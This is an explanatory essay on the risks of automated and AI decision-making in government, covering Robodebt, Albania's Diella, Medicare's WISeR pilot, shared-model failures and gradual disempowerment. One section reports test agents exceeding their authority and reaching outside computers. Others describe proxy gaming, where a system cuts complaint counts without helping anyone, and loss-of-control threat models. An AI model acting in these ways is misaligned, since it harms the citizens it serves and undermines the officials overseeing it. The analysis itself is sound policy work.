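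The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require testing, suitable data, record-keeping and human oversight. Public bodies must assess a system's effects on people's rights before first using it. Overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias, but the experiments Green reviewed suggest that awareness alone will not prevent it. The EU has postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act as passed in 2024 sets a deadline of August 2030 for systems that public authorities already use when the duties begin.

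The EU AI Act also does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A European version of Robodebt would therefore probably not be subject to the Act's high-risk duties, however many people it harmed. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions and ordinary benefits law could still apply.

Australia's reforms since Robodebt cover programs that follow fixed rules. From December 2026, government agencies must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their computer programs make, or help to make, using personal information. A new tribunal that opened in October 2024 must publish decisions that reach important legal conclusions, so a ruling like the one in 2017 should no longer go unnoticed. These changes are modest, since disclosure in a privacy policy does not prevent an unlawful debt. In November 2024, the government also began consulting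 on a general legal framework for automated decisions, which the Royal Commission had recommended in 2023.

### Whether to predict at all

Some researchers think better safeguards are not enough. In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan criticize the use of machine learning to predict what individuals will do and make decisions about them based on those predictions. They argue that problems with this practice are so common that developers should have to prove each system legitimate before anyone uses it.

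"Against Predictive Optimization" gives seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions of what they will do. An accurate prediction may not show which action would help. The agency may be unable to measure the outcome it cares about. The people it serves may differ from those in the training data. Much of a person's future is not predictable. Technical corrections cannot remove the differences in accuracy between groups. People may change their behaviour to get a better score. If the agency gives everyone a real chance to contest the result, it loses much of the speed and savings that made the system attractive.

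Most of these problems appear in the cases here. Colombian officials manipulated a poverty score, Amsterdam applied its model to a different population from the one in its training data, and the Dutch benefits model was trained partly on officials' mistakes. Defenders of prediction reply that without a score, the decision is left to people, who also make mistakes. According to Grimon and Mills, most children in California with a first confirmed case of maltreatment had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. Rittenhouse and colleagues found that before Allegheny introduced its tool, Black children were about 9 to 10 percentage points more likely to be investigated than white children with the same estimated potential for future maltreatment. The screeners never learned what happened to the families they had screened out, so they had little chance to improve.

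The reply is persuasive only where someone has shown that the score improves on the officials' decisions. The Colorado trial offers some evidence of this for child protection. But it also supports the objection that prediction is not enough, because the workers seem to have helped children by using their own judgement about where a visit would do good. The evidence for welfare fraud is much weaker. Before an agency used an algorithm, Green would require it to publish evidence that people make better decisions with the algorithm and to obtain public approval. This seems a reasonable compromise, because it allows useful tools but makes the agency prove that they are useful.

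The computer scientist Hilde Weerts advised the Dutch human rights institute on statistical tests for discrimination. Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination* reports her conclusion that such tests can measure a difference between groups but cannot show whether it is justified. Amnesty International thinks the Dutch government has handled fraud-detection systems so badly that it might do better to stop using them. Weerts partly agrees, but believes that a carefully built system could work in some cases. She doubts that it would be worth the cost of the experts needed to build and maintain it, and suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud in the first place.

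## Whether such failures could become a catastrophe for a whole society

Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits model ruined many families, but food supplies, policing and government continued in Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands. The Chinese famine shows that government by formula can do harm on a far larger scale. For a modern system to cause a catastrophe for a whole society, its errors would have to disrupt many essential services at once, last longer than people could cope, or continue because nobody could see them or because nobody had the power to stop them.

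The most credible near-term danger is a long outage of services that many agencies share. There is much less evidence that a state run by AI would stop serving its people, but that outcome would be harder to reverse. In late 2026, governments were giving AI less authority than their announcements suggested, so most of the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet.

### What governments had delegated by late 2026

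In September 2025 Albania's parliament approved a cabinet that included Diella, a chatbot with a female avatar, as minister of state for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Edi Rama gave it a role in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. A year later, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), it was still unclear what Diella did in tenders. The head of the procurement agency said the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications. Prosecutors were investigating alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella, though nothing suggested that anyone had used the chatbot for it.

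In November 2026 Rama announced a second procurement system, Gjoni. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* quotes his promise that anyone with concerns will be able to check the process by hand. According to MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of next year, which probably means 2027.

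In practice, Diella helps people use the government's online services. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that the latest version takes a request in ordinary language and carries out the steps, which makes it a simple agentic system. By its own count, it handles about 20,000 interactions a day, but this figure doesn't show how many requests it completes correctly. Helping a citizen obtain a document also involves much less power than choosing who wins a state contract.

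The United States has gone further with Medicare, its public health insurance program, which mainly covers people aged 65 and over. In January 2026 the agency that runs Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states, where doctors now need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, such as steroid injections in the spine. Six private companies review the requests with the help of AI. A clinician must review every refusal, so in principle the software never refuses treatment by itself.

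Hanson reports early delays in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In February, the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters at all. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks.

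*Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (Fu) quotes doctors who report blanket refusals and patients left in pain. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) says that government records show widespread delays and refusals and contain reports of patient harm. Cohen's organization, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, sued to obtain those records. The government's letters to the contractors do not establish that patients lost care they needed, and many of the faults the letters describe, such as a website that opened late, could have happened without AI.

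WISeR is also small compared with Medicare as a whole. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* cites an estimate that the procedures WISeR covers accounted for 5.3 per cent of 2024 spending in one major part of traditional Medicare. That figure is for the whole country, but the pilot covers only six states.

### Agents that exceed their authority

An AI agent in a government office would have to stay within the powers officials gave it, even when a forbidden step would finish the job faster. Current agents do not do this reliably. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that during tests, agents had exceeded their limits and in some cases reached the computers of outside organizations.

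Many of these were tests of hacking skill, in which agents had tools that a benefits office would have no reason to provide. The results therefore do not show how often an agent handling housing claims would open a tax file it had no right to see. Even a low rate would matter at the scale of a government. An agent that handled five million cases a year and exceeded its authority in one of every 10,000 would do so 500 times a year.

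Someone also has to be accountable for what the agent does. Albania never named a person legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the main opposition party has asked the Constitutional Court to settle the question.

### When agencies share a model

Suppose 50 agencies each run their own system, and each system independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing badly in any given month. The chance that all 50 fail in the same month is 0.01⁵⁰, or 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. If all the agencies instead use one model with the same monthly chance of failing, and its failure disables every agency's system, the chance that all 50 fail together is 1 per cent.

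| In any given month | 50 separate systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agencies failing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 39.5% | 1% |
| Chance that at least five fail | 0.015% | 1% |
| Chance that all 50 fail | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ | 1% |

The average number of failures is the same in both columns, so an auditor who examined one agency at a time would see no difference in risk. Over ten years, however, the agencies with the shared model have a 70 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹²⁰) of all failing in the same month at least once.

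Agencies that share only part of a system still face much of this danger. If half of each agency's risk comes from the shared model and half from its own faults, the chance of a joint failure is about 0.5 per cent a month. Buying from different vendors may not help, because two vendors can build on the same underlying model.

Shared errors also hurt individuals more. Suppose a family depends on three agencies, for income, housing and health care, and each wrongly refuses 5 per cent of applicants. If the errors are independent, all three will refuse about one family in 8,000. If the agencies use the same model and it misreads the same fact each time, they could all refuse one family in 20. Among ten million families, the number refused by all three would rise from 1,250 to 500,000.

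These examples assume the worst case. Real agencies would each use the model with their own data, instructions and staff, so a fault that ruined one agency's decisions might have no effect in another. A single repair could also fix the fault in every agency at once. A joint failure could threaten a whole society only if the agencies ran services that people cannot live without and were unable to switch quickly to another system.

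One supplier's software mistake can already disrupt many organizations. LB.ua, citing Bloomberg, reports that in November 2026 a fault at Microsoft cut customers off from their business email, and a failed update to an air traffic system halted flights in the United States. Several American banks also had outages, some because engineers had hurried to install security updates. They were hurrying partly because AI tools were finding so many weaknesses. AI can therefore cause organizations to fail at the same time even if they do not use it to make decisions.

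### When nobody can do the work by hand

On the night of 26 November 2026, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an attempt to break into its systems and took many of its online services down as a precaution. *DWP confirms cyber attack forced pension and benefits systems offline* (Stavrou and Martin) reports that the UK's 8.4 million Universal Credit claimants could not open their online journals. People could not make or update claims online. Ten days earlier, according to *DWP cyber attack* (Kelly, 2026), a House of Lords committee had called the country's resilience plans outdated.

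Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was "AI-enabled", citing its speed and nature. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) points out that he did not explain what the AI had done, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating his statement as a completed forensic finding. The outage is evidence of how much the department and its claimants depend on computers. Whatever the attackers used, it did not result from an error by a model that decides benefits.

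The department assigned 600 extra staff to its telephone lines, according to LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham*. If each took 40 calls a day, they would need 350 working days to speak to every Universal Credit claimant once. The telephone lines could work as a substitute only if most claimants did not need to call.

The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) kept making regular payments while the attack disrupted its websites. Digi24, relaying the Guardian, reports that some claimants were paid late and others were still waiting after the weekend, but DWP saw no sign that the attack had caused any delays. The department let people backdate new claims and promised not to penalize anyone who missed an appointment because of the outage. It had the main Universal Credit website running again by 2 December, although other services were still returning. It had also rehearsed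 for an attack like this. The outage is evidence that a government can limit the damage when its payments do not depend on its websites.

A longer failure would be more dangerous in an agency that had lost the staff who could assess claims without software. Suppose its system decides 100,000 cases a week and then stops for two weeks, leaving a backlog of 200,000. If the system can handle 110,000 a week afterwards, the backlog shrinks by 10,000 a week and takes 20 weeks to clear.

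| Cases that staff can decide by hand each week | Backlog after two weeks | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 100,000 | 10 weeks |
| 10,000 | 180,000 | 18 weeks |
| 0 | 200,000 | 20 weeks |

These figures assume the system works again after two weeks. If it does not, the agency with no trained staff can decide no cases, and training new caseworkers takes months.

Agencies may lose experienced staff before their AI is ready to replace them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which employers spend less on training people for a task, and fewer workers choose to learn it, because they expect a machine to take it over. If a government stops recruiting caseworkers this year because it expects to have an AI agent in five years, it will have fewer experienced people to take over if the agent fails.

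Many families would go without food or lose their homes if benefits stopped for several weeks, but councils, charities and emergency cash could help as long as everything else still worked. To become a catastrophe for the whole society, the failure would also have to reach bank payments, food distribution or electricity. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano describes a point at which a society could no longer recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail together. No government had automated its essential services to that extent by late 2026.

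### When the figures improve and conditions get worse

Christiano's essay also describes a slower kind of failure, which begins with the problem of proxies. People can pursue a goal more easily when they can measure it, and Christiano argues that machine learning widens this difference because developers can train a model very effectively towards anything they can score. *Sam Clarke's Shortform* gives the example of a system trained to get as much positive feedback as possible from its operator.

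Suppose a benefits office receives 20,000 complaints a month and gives an AI system £1 million to reduce them. The system could spend the money solving 10,000 people's problems at £100 each, which would halve the number of complaints. Or it could spend it on a longer complaint form and automatic replies, which would cut complaints to 4,000 and help nobody. A system judged only by the number of complaints would choose the form, and the office's figures would look excellent while claimants were worse off.

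Officials can correct this by adding another measure, such as a survey of claimants. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while. As more of society runs on these systems, however, people would find the corrections too hard to work out themselves and would leave them to automated trial and error, which also needs a measurable target. In the last stage, any large-scale attempt at repair would fail because of the combined effect of millions of systems pursuing simple goals.

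WISeR is a small example of the first step. It is meant to prevent wasteful treatment, but the government cannot measure waste directly, so it pays each contractor a share of the spending the contractor averts. A contractor can therefore earn as much by refusing a necessary procedure as by refusing a useless one. The designers anticipated this, so a contractor loses its payment for a case when the patient wins an appeal, and low scores on quality measures also reduce its pay.

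The appeal rule works only if patients appeal. Suppose a contractor earns $500 for each refusal and wrongly refuses 100 patients, and ten of them appeal and win. The contractor gives up $5,000 and keeps $45,000 for the other 90. The real payments and appeal rates may be quite different, but the contractor will keep some money for its mistakes unless every wronged patient appeals or the quality measures catch the rest.

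Christiano's argument is weakest where it moves from bad targets to a society that can no longer notice them. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* questions whether this outcome is likely enough to worry about, though its author considers none of the objections decisive. People have corrected bad official targets many times, and they can use AI to look for the harm, for example by comparing a ministry's figures with hospital records or interviewing a random sample of claimants. Christiano himself has said that people will more likely than not solve the underlying technical problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

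Checks on a government's AI system require information from outside it. A government may stop running household surveys to save money because its AI already estimates hardship every day. If that AI also decides who receives help, it can make the same mistake in both tasks, and its estimates will appear to confirm its decisions. Deaths are harder to miss in a country with independent doctors, registrars and newspapers. Those sources would also have to disappear or lose their influence for worsening conditions to stay hidden until they threatened the whole society.

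### When the state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues consider a danger that could arise without any system malfunctioning. Governments serve their people partly because of elections and courts, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes, staff offices and fight. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey and enough taxpayers to fund them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI could do this work, governments would lose much of their reason to look after the public.

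Suppose a government collects 80 per cent of its revenue from people's wages and spending, and the rest from companies whose work AI does. A policy that makes people 10 per cent poorer costs the government 8 per cent of its revenue. If people provide only 10 per cent of the revenue, the same policy costs it 1 per cent. In the second case, a government that cares only about its budget would have much less reason to avoid harming people.

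Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to show that a government can become less responsive to its people when it depends less on them. These states live mainly on income such as oil money, so they need less tax from their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

AI would also weaken people's ability to resist. Soldiers and police officers, who usually have relatives among the public, can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. A government with automated weapons and surveillance would depend less on their consent, and might predict a protest and stop it before it began. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for most citizens to use in their own defence.

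Governments would have reasons to accept each step. AI might process claims faster than clerks, and it might not take bribes or build a rival centre of power. A country that refused to use it might fall behind its neighbours in defence or trade. Companies that profited from AI could also use their money to influence politicians and public opinion, which would make the change harder to stop.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably, with less crime and better public services, but have little say in how the state is run. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to keep their basic freedoms or meet their basic needs. Relative disempowerment would be easy to mistake for success because the usual measures of good government would be improving.

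Two examples count against this argument. Governments spend heavily on retired people, partly because they vote, even though they do little paid work and will never serve in the army. Norway earns a great deal from oil and still has a responsive democracy, though it had strong institutions before it found oil and continues to tax its citizens. These examples suggest that votes and political habits can protect people who are not economically useful. They are weaker evidence about a country where almost nobody is economically useful, because pensioners have working children and Norway still needs its workers.

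The argument also assumes that AI will become able to replace most workers, officials and soldiers. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios combine gradual human disempowerment with uninterrupted progress in AI. But if most people lost their income, society might become too unstable to keep building power stations and data centres. Social breakdown could therefore interrupt progress in AI, though it would itself be a disaster.

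Nobody can test the central claim yet, because every government in history has needed large numbers of people. Kulveit and colleagues also say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. The lack of a plan is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't show how likely disempowerment is.

### Correction, slow adoption and better models

Governments eventually stopped most of the failing systems described so far, some within months and others after several years. Courts, auditors, journalists and elected politicians all helped.

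The same institutions are still examining newer systems. In May 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials should have submitted WISeR to Congress before it took effect. A Republican-led House committee then approved a ban on funding it. The ban did not become law, and in July a Senate motion to consider a repeal failed 46 to 50, so the pilot continued. Critics had still obtained the records and argued their case, and they could try again.

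This record is the best reason to expect future failures to remain limited too. But correction worked because people who were harmed could reach someone outside the system with the power to act, and because staff could recheck the decisions. Losing trained staff or independent information would remove some of that protection. Slow correction is also more dangerous in some services than in others, because a country that can survive four years of false debts could not survive four years of errors in distributing food.

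*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which many moderate disruptions weaken a society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. A benefits outage that might cause hardship and a parliamentary inquiry in an ordinary winter could do far more damage during a war or a pandemic, in a country that had already closed its local offices.

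Governments may adopt AI too slowly for much of this to happen. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the critics of predictive optimization, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will probably change society over decades, as electricity did. Organizations have to change their rules, jobs and habits before they can fully use a new technology, and they move most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Albania's slow progress with Diella supports this view.

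Slow adoption gives governments time to find errors and keep a manual alternative, but it does not remove every risk. Gradual disempowerment could still happen over decades. Use of a system can also grow very quickly once it is ready, as it did with HMRC's child benefit checks in October 2025. Attackers can adopt AI without going through government procurement, so even a government that uses almost no AI can lose its services to an AI-assisted attack. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in such attacks from September 2026, which exploited old weaknesses faster, more persistently and at lower cost.

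Better models may also remove many of the old errors. A capable system checking a student's benefit claim could detect that her wages stopped in December and request her payroll record, whereas Robodebt averaged people's income. It could also explain a decision in her own language and answer her questions at night. If it made fewer mistakes than overworked staff, refusing to use it would also harm people.

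Greater accuracy would not help people whom a government intended to persecute, or restore a state's reason to serve citizens it no longer needed. It could also make officials more willing to close the offices that would take over in an emergency. Suppose an old system fails for two days every year, while staff handle urgent cases by hand. A better system fails once in 20 years, but the staff have gone and the outage lasts 30 days. The better system is down for fewer days in total, 30 instead of 40, but far more families could manage 20 gaps of two days than a month without money for food.
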